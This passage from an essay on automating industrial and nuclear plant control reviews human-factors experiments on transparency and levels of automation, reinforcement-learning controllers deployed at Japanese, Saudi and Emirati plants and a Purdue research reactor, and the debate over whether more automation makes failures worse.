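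The critics' main practical proposal is therefore a display that shows the automation's activity, goals and next steps. Researchers call this transparency, a word with two opposite meanings. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish automation that people can see into, which Dekker and Woods' followers want, from automation that people see through, as if it were not there. The Boeing 737 MAX had software of the second kind, a system that adjusted the aircraft's pitch and that its developers deliberately kept out of the pilots' view. When it received unreliable sensor readings, pilots had to deal with a system they barely knew existed.

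Researchers at Halden have tested such displays on licensed operators in full-scope simulators. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, made the automation malfunction in two ways. Some displays described the automation's activity in graphics and words, while with others operators had to infer it from the plant's behaviour. In the first experiment, the added information had no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, but the results suggested changes to the display. In the second, the display made a clear difference.

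Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report on three experiments with licensed crews. In two of them, displays showed what the interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and programs were doing, and performance appeared to benefit. These may be the two that Britt and colleagues described, so it would be unwise to count the two reports as four separate experiments.

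In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures and controlled the plant itself, and crews followed its work on displays designed for the purpose. This time Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the benefit. Jamieson seems to have described this experiment in the 2011 talk. The software, called an agent, took a simulated reactor from a cold start towards half power. One display showed the agent's current action and planned activities, and another divided the start-up into sectors so that operators could see its progress. When a problem came up, the agent paused and held the plant steady until the operator pressed "Continue".

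Operators liked the design, thought it gave a good overview and trusted the automation more because of it. But overall performance with the agent was no better than without it, and operators were worse at detecting problems, so the added trust may not have been a benefit. Operators also found the agent's strategy unclear when it paused and they had to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning call the experiment complicated because it also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, so the displays may not have caused the poor results.

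An AI system that diagnoses an upset and carries out a response would be much more like this agent than like a pressure controller. The evidence for transparency is therefore weakest for the kind of machine where transparency would matter most. A gauge can show what a controller is doing, but an agent's activity includes a diagnosis, a plan and reasons for rejecting other plans, which an operator may not have time to read during an alarm flood.

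Research in other fields has not filled the gap. American military researchers have the most ambitious theory of what an agent should display, and Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on it. Performance did not always improve as predicted. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent. The experimenters also interpreted the theory differently from one display to the next, so it is hard to credit even the successes to the theory.

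### The defence of levels

David Kaber, whose experiments with Endsley did much to establish research on levels of automation, defended levels in a 2018 position paper, and the journal invited critics to reply. Kaber conceded that experiments on levels often contradict each other and that operators in complex systems may not behave as the models predict. But Kaber argued that levels are useful to designers and are the best tool researchers have to offer, so nobody should discard them without a replacement. Kaber noted that the car industry's standards body had adopted six levels of driving automation, as evidence that engineers find levels useful. Kaber also wanted finer levels that would predict performance better.

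Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not useful, especially to designers of dangerous plants. Most of the support for its predictions comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments in a leading review used anyone else. Halden's experiments on procedure automation largely failed to show the expected pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that finer levels would help, because testing them would take enormous amounts of data on human performance. Another researcher had predicted in 1985 that such data would probably never exist, and they thought this had proved correct. The car industry's levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in driving.

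They also rejected the demand for a replacement model, and they were right to. If a model gives designers false confidence that operators will cope, the lack of a better one does not make it safer to use.

Kaber's position is stronger if levels are used to describe a design and not to predict how people will perform. Somebody has to decide whether the nitrogen valve may open without the operator's approval, whatever the display shows. The critics make such decisions too. The Halden agent paused whenever it met a problem, so its designers had decided that a person would act in an upset. In the 2011 talk, Jamieson listed the aspects of an agent that operators might want to control, first its autonomy, "a.k.a. level of automation", and then its speed and the way it handles errors.

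Critics answer that designers have many other decisions to make, for which research on levels offers no guidance. When Jamieson, Skraaning and their colleagues planned the control of a highly automated nuclear plant, they had to decide whether operators should deal with dozens of separate automatic systems or with one agent that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with that agent. At Milford Haven, where two operators shared a flood of alarms, the second decision would have mattered as much as the choice between levels 5 and 6.

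In practice the two sides are closer than they appear, since both recommend transparency. In slides from a 2018 talk, which the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF put online, Kaber presents it as a way to reduce the pitfalls of automation. Researchers who hold that more automation leads to worse trouble when it fails also recommend it as a remedy, in slides on a NASA website. A designer could accept all of this, use the ten levels to record which actions need approval, and still test the whole arrangement on operators before trusting it.

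### Critics who favour adaptive automation

Jamieson and Skraaning, two of these critics, are at least wary of adaptive systems, which reallocate tasks during an event. They warn that if the right level of automation depends on the circumstances and the operator's state, researchers will end up describing one unique situation after another and will have no general predictions to give designers.

Fernandes and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They criticize a fixed division of work for treating the operator as an uninformed supervisor. They think adaptive automation, combined with training and more capable software, offers the best chance of keeping performance, reliability and safety high in the control room, but they treat its benefits as a working hypothesis and say its safety problems are hard to foresee.

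Their colleagues at Halden have tried a simple version. Operators ran a normal procedure on a simulator with software that carried out most of the steps and could adapt to minor deviations. At first, most of them followed along on paper to check it, but they stopped once they saw that the software did what they expected and the screen showed what they needed. They liked that it stopped when a disturbance interfered and showed them what it had detected, which helped them diagnose the problem.

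This exploratory study covered routine work and did not measure whether the plant was safer. The operators welcomed help with long, ordinary sequences but tended to take back control in critical ones. Adaptive automation for upsets would instead give the machine more to do when the situation becomes critical. These operators had time to think, and an overloaded crew might choose differently. But a designer who plans to have the machine take over critical tasks should expect some operators to want them back.

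## The case for letting the machine run the plant

Some engineers want the machine to handle critical tasks and normally control the plant, during upsets as well as ordinary running, while people set its goals and limits. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) calls this industrial autonomy, in which a plant can learn and adapt well enough to respond with minimal human interaction, freeing operators to improve the process.

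One argument for letting the machine run the plant is speed. One crude oil unit in Japan has 930 sensors. An operator who looked at each for a second would need more than 15 minutes, and by then the first readings would be out of date. A computer can read them all every few seconds, at any hour, and can move a dozen valves at once. A machine that always runs the plant is also already in control when an upset starts, whereas an adaptive system has to transfer control when the operator is busiest.

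The other part is staffing, since experienced operators are retiring. Honeywell (2026), an American supplier of control systems, argues that AI agents could let newcomers run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Bainbridge feared that automation would make operators lose their skill, but if skilled operators are leaving anyway, manual control preserves that skill only where a company can hire and train successors.

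### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The longest-running example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain and snow changed the air temperature too suddenly for the ordinary controllers to compensate.

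Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, gave the job to a reinforcement learning program. Such a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns which actions bring a high total score. It trained on a simulator of the column, and engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, including data from periods with problems. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In January 2022, the program got direct control of the valves and kept it for 35 days. During that time, no operator had to take over and all the product met its specification.

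Operators were uneasy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nothing was wrong, but if operators can't tell an unfamiliar good move from a fault, their power to switch the AI off is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

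JSR's successor at the plant, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system after about a year. By then, Yokogawa (2023) reported, it had worked through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. It has run for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rules limit what the system can do, the plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment still work, and operators can return to conventional control.

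Whether the column went through a real upset depends on the definition. A sudden cold shower was a small upset, since the ordinary controllers could not correct for it and a person had to. But operators had dealt with such weather for years, and engineers could include it in the simulator. The companies do not report a stuck valve, a failed pump or a false level reading while the AI was in control. Sakura's team had also looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions, which suited the aim of saving labour but made it hard to learn about rare faults.

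### Refineries, gas and plastics

Larger installations followed. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks began with a two-day trial on another butadiene unit, at the Kawasaki refinery (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021). They started continuous operation just over a year later (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation*, 2023) and then added the refinery's crude oil unit (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation*, 2024). At Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, several cooperating AI agents control the removal of acid gas (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). Honeywell and the plastics maker Borouge have tried AI agents in live production at Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates.

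| Unit | What the AI handles | Time in control | Disturbances reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki | 363 sensors, 9 valves | Since January 2023 | Changes in throughput |
| Crude oil distillation, Kawasaki | 930 sensors, 13 valves | Since January 2024 | Changes of crude oil and throughput |
| Acid gas removal, Fadhili | The core process of the unit | In service by October 2025 | Changes in ambient conditions |
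| Petrochemical production, Ruwais | Process abnormalities | Trials in 2025, proof of concept complete by January 2026 | No particular event |

A change of crude oil is a serious test of control because the new oil boils differently, and the AI has to readjust many valves together while keeping 24 important values near their targets. Preferred Networks reports that the AI did this more stably and efficiently than people. But the refinery plans these changes and makes them repeatedly, so the developers had examples to learn from. The announcements do not describe the limits or shutdown systems that back up the AI at Kawasaki.

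At Fadhili, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them through the existing control system, so that its safety functions still applied. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas. Operators intervened much less often, which is welcome in normal operation but gives them less practice for abnormal conditions.

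Honeywell's Experion Cognition targets upsets most directly. Its agents act for the operator to resolve abnormal situations, ideally before an alarm sounds. In several pilots, it predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead, which would be valuable time at the methanol tank. Honeywell gives no figure for false predictions, which matter more when the machine acts on them. The imaginary adviser described earlier raised 525 false alerts a year, and an agent with the same error rate would disturb a healthy plant that often.

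The reported gains at Ruwais are also mostly forecasts. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) mentions a potential 20 per cent cut in downtime but describes no upset that the agents resolved. Honeywell expects operators to take on a wider area of responsibility as the agents do more. An operator in charge of two units would have twice as much to understand if the agents in both stopped working, for example after a power failure.

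Companies are building AI into control systems without waiting for better evidence. Yokogawa made AI functions standard in its main control system and began selling that version on 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

### A reactor in Indiana, adjusted from Idaho

Nuclear engineers have not gone as far. In July 2026, researchers in Idaho announced that they had remotely adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that they first used a conventional digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model.

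The model worked with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real reactor using live data. Computers in Idaho calculated how far an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions through a cloud service in Virginia. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could still override the instructions.

The PUR-1 test aimed to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, so it included no upset. It showed that a distant computer can control a reactor in real time, which is mainly an achievement in communication and control. PUR-1 suited the test because it had switched to digital equipment in 2019. As of 2025, it was still the only facility the NRC had licensed with a fully digital safety and control system (American Nuclear Society, *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development*, 2025). Slides that Idaho National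 Laboratory (2026) put online from a related project give its goal as validating "semi-autonomous control", which is more modest than some of the publicity suggests.

Interest in remote control comes largely from microreactors, which are small enough to power a mine or an isolated town. A full crew at each site could make the electricity too expensive. Purdue University expects one control centre to run many small reactors from a distance. A storm or a software fault could upset several of them at once, and a crew sized for one upset would be too small. This is a strong reason to give each reactor a controller that can handle an upset without the crew. Any remote reactor must also respond safely if its connection to the centre fails.

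American licensing rules do not yet accommodate this plan. The NRC has traditionally required a licensed operator at the controls whenever a power reactor is running. Developers can first build test reactors under the Energy Department's authority, and four advanced reactors had achieved a chain reaction that way by early July (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use data from government demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). A company could therefore collect evidence about an AI controller in a test reactor and submit it later, but the rule does not itself permit an unstaffed control room.

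Microsoft and the Energy Department have a $60 million partnership that includes AI to automate reactor control, according to Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

### Building a controller for emergencies

Researchers train AI on simulators because they cannot cause real reactor accidents. Korean groups have done much of this work. A controller for emergencies needs a way to diagnose the accident, a way to choose actions, and a fallback.

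For diagnosis, engineers simulate many accidents, such as pipe breaks of different sizes in different places. They label each run with its cause and train a neural network to match the changing readings to the label. Because the diagnosis depends on how the readings change over time, many groups use long short-term memory networks, which process measurements in sequence and retain information from earlier ones. The network outputs a probability for each accident in the training set.

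The part that chooses actions is called the policy. Lee, Seong and Kim (2018), in *Autonomous operation algorithm for safety systems of nuclear power plants*, arranged a plant's safety functions, systems and components in a hierarchy and trained a network of this kind to operate the safety systems on a simulator. Other researchers use reinforcement learning. The policy then learns to make the expected value of

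*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

as large as possible, where each *r* is the score at one time step and *γ*, a number just below 1, makes later scores count slightly less.

For the methanol tank, suppose the score each minute is minus the pressure error, with a penalty of 2 for a large valve movement, ignoring *γ*. If the policy leaves the nitrogen valve alone, the errors over the next three minutes are 5, 8 and 11, for a total score of −24. If it opens the valve, the errors are 5, 3 and 1, and the total with the penalty is −11. The second total is higher, so the policy learns to open the valve. The engineers never wrote a rule for a failed nitrogen controller, but they did have to choose the score and simulate the fault.

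A policy can sometimes handle a task it was not trained on. Bae, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*, trained a policy to control the pressure and volume of a reactor's coolant while the coolant heated up during start-up. The policy also had substantial success when they used it to cool the reactor down. This result is encouraging, although the physics was the same in both tasks and all the equipment worked.

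Two other Korean researchers, Kang and Lee, reported that their system for nuclear emergencies cut the number of operator tasks by 95 per cent. The cut in workload may be smaller, because some tasks take longer than others. If an emergency involved 200 tasks, 190 might take ten seconds each and the other ten might take two minutes each because they need judgement. A machine that took over the 190 short tasks would remove 95 per cent of the tasks but only about 61 per cent of the time. The operator would be left with only the hard tasks, which was Bainbridge's complaint about automation in general. The cut would still greatly help a crew in a hurry, if the machine did its share correctly.

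### Faults outside the training data

Years of steady operation are weak evidence of how a controller would handle a rare fault. Suppose a column like the one in Yokkaichi suffers a serious equipment fault about once in ten years. The chance of seeing none in four years is about two in three. A four-year record without trouble would then be likely even if the AI could not handle such a fault.

Engineers would need far more cases for statistical proof. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails in fewer than one upset in ten, it would have to handle 29 independent upsets without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At one serious fault every ten years, that would take 290 years of operation. To show that it fails in fewer than one in a hundred, it would have to handle 299.

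Supporters answer that a simulator can produce 299 upsets overnight. They would build a library of faults and train and test the controller on all of it. If a unit has 50 devices and each can fail in three ways, there are 150 single faults, about 11,000 pairs and about 529,000 combinations of three. If each run took a minute, a hundred computers could run all of these in under four days, while a human crew could not practise even a thousandth of them.

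This is a good answer for faults that engineers can describe, but it doesn't cover faults missing from the library, and simulators are often least accurate when a plant is far from its normal state. An engineer listing the failures of individual devices might well leave out a combination like the simultaneous loss of generators and instruments at Forsmark. Operators' training has the same gap, as Bainbridge recognised, but operators can also do things that no one listed. At Vandellós they went and turned valves by hand, whereas a policy can only choose among the actions its designers gave it.

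Another reply is to make the controller detect situations it was not trained to handle. An ordinary diagnosis network cannot do this reliably, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the accidents it was trained on. It may therefore give an unfamiliar fault a 90 per cent chance of being a familiar one. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* (Yang and Kim, 2020) adds a way to identify accidents that were not in the training data.

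One common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the originals. It learns to do this well for the situations in its training data, so when the reconstruction is poor, the plant is probably in an unfamiliar state. The method can detect an odd combination of readings, such as the falling pressure and rising pressurizer level at Three Mile Island, even if each reading is within its usual range.

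The designer still has to choose how poor a reconstruction must be before the controller treats a situation as unfamiliar. A strict setting makes the controller give up control during harmless variations, and a loose one lets it carry on through a new fault that resembles an old one. The loose setting is more dangerous because the controller would quickly apply the wrong remedy.

More general AI might reason about a new fault from its knowledge of physics. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a plan along these lines, which would use AI agents and physics-based models to control a new type of reactor from commissioning onwards. Zaremba (2026) objects in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* that nuclear safety depends on transparency, and no one can see how large language models reach their answers. This objection is weaker for a small controller. In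 Yokkaichi, engineers trained the model further whenever its behaviour was hard to explain, which was feasible because it controlled only two valves.

### When the readings are wrong

Machines, like people, make mistakes when a sensor fails. In the tank example, if the gauge sticks at the target value while the real pressure falls, the policy calculates an error of zero. Because it loses points for moving the valve, it does nothing. More training on correct readings would only reinforce that choice. The coordinating software at Nanjing failed in much the same way.

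Campus Alert Archive's *Three Times the Licensed Power for Nearly a Year* reports that the PUR-1 reactor ran at about three times its licensed limit of 12 kilowatts from October 2019 to September 2020. Staff had replaced the instruments, and calibration errors made the power look lower than it was. The excess was too small to damage anything. But an AI controller that relied on those instruments would have held the reactor at the wrong power, perhaps more steadily than a person could. A safety system that used the same readings would have acted too late.

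One advantage of the machine is that it can continuously compare measurements with each other, if its designers build in the checks. If 20 tonnes of liquid an hour flow into a vessel and nothing flows out, the vessel must hold five tonnes more after 15 minutes, whatever the valve indicator shows. The operators at Milford Haven missed this comparison, but a computer could make it every second for every vessel in a refinery. Such checks are good at catching a single faulty instrument, but much less useful when one mistake, such as a shared calibration error, affects all the instruments together.

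### What the controller falls back on

Supporters do not expect the AI to handle everything. The existing safety equipment stays in place in every installation whose safeguards the companies describe. If the AI fails, the protection system should still trip the plant at its fixed limit, which makes the AI's mistakes less dangerous as long as the AI cannot disable the protection system and the two do not depend on the same faulty sensor.

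A controller that detects an unfamiliar fault before the limit is reached could also return control to the operator. Staff in Yokkaichi say they can simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation, but for that column this used to mean 96 rounds of valve adjustments a day. The AI has spared operators up to 140,000 rounds over four years, and newcomers may never have made one. Veterans could take over most easily, but their retirement was a reason for installing the AI. If the controller hands over only when a fault is unfamiliar, the operator will always receive the hardest cases, with no time to prepare.

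Falling back on a shutdown avoids that handover. It suits a plant that can stop quickly and stay safe without help, as a microreactor with nobody on site would have to. The AI's main task there would be to prevent needless shutdowns, and a mistake would usually mean lost electricity output. A refinery is a harder case because its managers try to avoid shutdowns. They would want the controller to keep running the plant through an unfamiliar fault for as long as possible, which is the situation in which there is least evidence that it works well.

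## Does more automation make its failures worse?

A controller that keeps a plant running through unfamiliar faults will sometimes stop or make a mistake, and a person then has to take over. Many human-factors researchers expect that person to cope worse the more the machine had been doing. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works. When it fails, performance suffers more because people have lost track of the situation. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, described earlier, is among the results that suggested the idea.

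Even if more automation does make failures worse, a plant doesn't necessarily have to automate less. Suppose automating the response to low pressure in the methanol tank saves the operator 4 minutes whenever it works and adds 36 minutes whenever it fails. It saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one upset out of ten, because nine savings of 4 minutes equal one loss of 36. The calculation changes if a single failure could blow up the tank. A designer therefore needs to know how large the loss is, but most of the evidence is about whether there is one.

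### Three aids and two ways to fail

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the claim with a later version of AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft cabin that Sauer's group used. The cabin's air supply runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator must identify which of nine faults has occurred, order the right repair, and then control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair takes.

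The researchers trained 56 engineering students for a day and divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second group's aid diagnosed each fault, and the third group's aid also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and carried out the actions once the student approved them, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

The test consisted of five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The three groups with aids used them for the next three blocks and worked without them in the last. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave their first wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

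| | Aid diagnoses | Aid also recommends | Aid also acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault with the aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range with the aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| People who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control by hand after losing the aid, compared with before | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

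When the aids worked, the most automated one helped most, and its users reported the largest drop in workload. They identified faults faster even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis, apparently because they spent less effort checking the diagnosis. When a diagnosis was hard to verify, they tended to skip the test adjustments that would have confirmed it.

Losing the aid hurt only the group whose aid had carried out the actions. The other two groups had become better at stabilising the cabin by hand, as expected with practice, but this group had not. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the other two groups (F(1,38) = 4.46, p < 0.05), although Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. All three groups could still diagnose faults as well as before. The students had used their aids for only two hours, so the experiment may understate the effect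 on operators who use such aids for months or years.

The wrong diagnosis misled people in all three aid groups, whereas 13 of 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the aid groups could easily be due to chance, and with groups this small, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Still, the results give no sign that an aid that only diagnoses is safer when it is wrong than one that also acts.

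Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while people who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid, and the simulation stopped as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who accepted it, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. A rule requiring operators to check the instruments before approving the computer's advice would not have helped them.

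Seeing the aid fail beforehand did help. The wrong diagnosis misled nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, but only two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start of the session. This supports the earlier suggestion that instructors let an AI adviser fail during simulator training.

### Combining 18 experiments

Wickens and colleagues base their case on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one with three aids, which three of them published with another researcher in 2014. The experiments measured different things on different scales, so the researchers converted everything to ranks. Manual work got rank 0, and systems with more automation ranked higher. This order was always clear because no experiment compared a system that did a lot at an early stage with one that did a little at a later stage. The researchers also ranked performance, treating two systems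 as tied unless their performance differed significantly.

For each experiment they then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the systems two at a time. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated system did better, *D* the number in which it did worse, *n* the number of pairs and *T* the number of ties in performance. If no two systems tie on automation,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*n*(*n* − *T*)).

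τ ranges from −1, where more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, where it always goes with better performance. For example, when the students lost their aids and had to control by hand, the group whose aid had acted did worse than each of the other two groups, which tied. So *C* is 0, *D* is 2, *n* is 3 and *T* is 1, and τ is −2/√6, or −0.82.

Ranks keep the direction of a difference but discard its size, so an effect that the experimenters called weak has become a number close to the minimum. The averages in the table therefore show how consistently the experiments agree on the direction, and a plant designer can't use them to estimate how much performance would drop.

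| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must resume the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant. The best-supported result is that automation helps while it is working. It is less certain that automation does harm when people resume the task, since only five of the nine experiments found such harm.

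The researchers also looked for the point at which the harm begins. Six experiments compared systems that only gather and analyse information with systems that help choose the action, and the average for resuming the task was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in deciding and acting wherever they may have to take over. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments. In one of them, the experiment with three aids, only the aid that carried out actions harmed later manual control, while the aid that recommended them did not. That result supports having operators move the valves more than it supports having them choose what to do.

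Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in their reply to Kaber that the four experiments with participants other than students give little support to the effect. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people resumed the task, and there the degree of automation made no difference.

Another of the four studies deserves more weight than it gets in their table. Manzey and colleagues describe how Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm. This is the lumberjack pattern in trained professionals, although wrong advice caused it rather than the loss of the automation. The result also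 differs from the student experiment, in which wrong advice misled people about equally with all three aids.

### The Halden experiments

Nuclear operators work in crews, know their plant well and follow procedures, so they might cope with failures that a student could not handle. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four older experiments from the Halden project. One was the 1998 experiment described earlier, but they could not reliably classify its scenarios by level of automation. The other three provide more evidence on how operators cope.

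In the 2009 experiment, described earlier, a software agent took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. Jamieson and Skraaning reasoned that if a machine did nearly all the work, operators should sometimes have fallen out of the loop. They looked for those occasions in video, simulator logs, interviews, scores for situation awareness and task performance, and the button presses of a process expert, who marked whenever a crew seemed to lose or regain its grip on events. They searched for unusually poor results and filtered them, which left 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, against 127 in which they were not. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

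This is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. A search for outliers can find a crew that lost track completely, but if the agent made every crew a little slower, no crew would stand out. As mentioned earlier, operators also seem to have been worse at detecting problems when they had the agent, which is closer to what supporters of the effect would predict.

The first of two experiments in 2002, run on a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, compared computerised procedures with different degrees of automation. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no significant effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. The test's degrees of freedom would fit six people each trying three versions, and an experiment that small would detect only very large effects.

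It is also unclear who the participants were. One of Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on the experiment says that they were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. A table on a later slide lists them as licensed operators. The first description is probably correct, because it is specific and appears among the possible reasons why the experiment found no effect. The entry in the table is identical to the one for the other 2002 experiment, so somebody may have copied it. When Jamieson and Skraaning used the same table in their reply to Kaber, they included only the other experiment. The French experiment should therefore not count as evidence about licensed operators.

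The more important experiment was at Halden. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, and each used four degrees of procedure automation, from manual upwards. Skraaning and Jamieson describe a scenario that resembles the start of the accident at Three Mile Island. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve behind it. Later a disturbance, such as a steam leak, set off the relief system again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. Finally the reactor shut down automatically and the same thing happened a third time. Some crews found the solution early, some late and some not at all, so results varied enough for an effect of automation to show.

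| Measure | With more automation | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change | |
| Task performance | No significant change | |
| Workload | No significant change | |
| Situation awareness | Better | F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' rating of their cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69, p = 0.01 |
| Operators' rating of their out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

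In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) concluded that the better awareness contradicts the lumberjack model. They advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

The operators' own ratings, however, followed the predicted pattern and changed more clearly than awareness did. The effect sizes for the overall tests in the table, calculated as 3*F*/(3*F* + 63), are 0.11 for awareness, 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for out-of-the-loop difficulties. A value of 1 would mean that automation explained all the relevant variation. The slides give 0.30 for awareness, but that figure comes from a separate test for a steady rise from one degree of automation to the next.

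### A failed valve is not failed automation

The most serious objection from Wickens and colleagues is that a valve in the plant failed in this experiment, while the automated procedure system worked as designed. They see no reason why a more capable assistant that keeps working should make people worse at handling a plant fault, and it might well make them better.

An experiment on British rail signalling fits this argument. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson gave expert signallers three levels of automation, from setting every route by hand to a system that sets routes from the timetable and resolves conflicts between trains. The signallers reported less workload at each higher level, both in normal running and when trains were disrupted. The automation itself kept working during the disruption. Signallers in an earlier study had reported no drop in workload during disruption,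 so even this benefit is not guaranteed.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a partial answer. The procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, because the conditions for its next step had not been met, so the crew did lose its help. But the stop also gave the crew a clue about the fault, so the experiment tested a milder problem than a system that misleads the crew by reporting the valve as closed.

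The result is awkward to classify. Jamieson and Skraaning listed it under routine performance in 2018 but treated it as performance after a failure in their 2020 paper. Wickens and colleagues quote them as writing that they had no measure of routine performance, and add that nobody can test a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure without one.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important different plant values had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that pausing a simulation to ask such questions disrupts the work, and that the 2014 meta-analysis itself included indirect signs of awareness,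 such as operators' errors. Their complaint about a double standard is fair, but the objection still stands. At Three Mile Island, every operator would have rated the amount of water in the reactor as important, but they misjudged how much there was.

Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance. Skraaning and Jamieson have the stronger argument here. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the chance of detecting an effect to 94 per cent, and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). Endsley later argued that the rise in awareness might not be real either, because the confidence intervals overlapped. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that this is a statistical mistake when each crew is compared with itself, because the intervals include differences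 between crews that the test removes.

Wickens and colleagues think the operators' ratings deserve more weight because they address the question most directly, but Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may simply have been unused to the new system or disliked automation. Both explanations are possible, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone closed a valve late. But when experienced operators report that a system is harder to keep up with, a designer should find out why before installing it.

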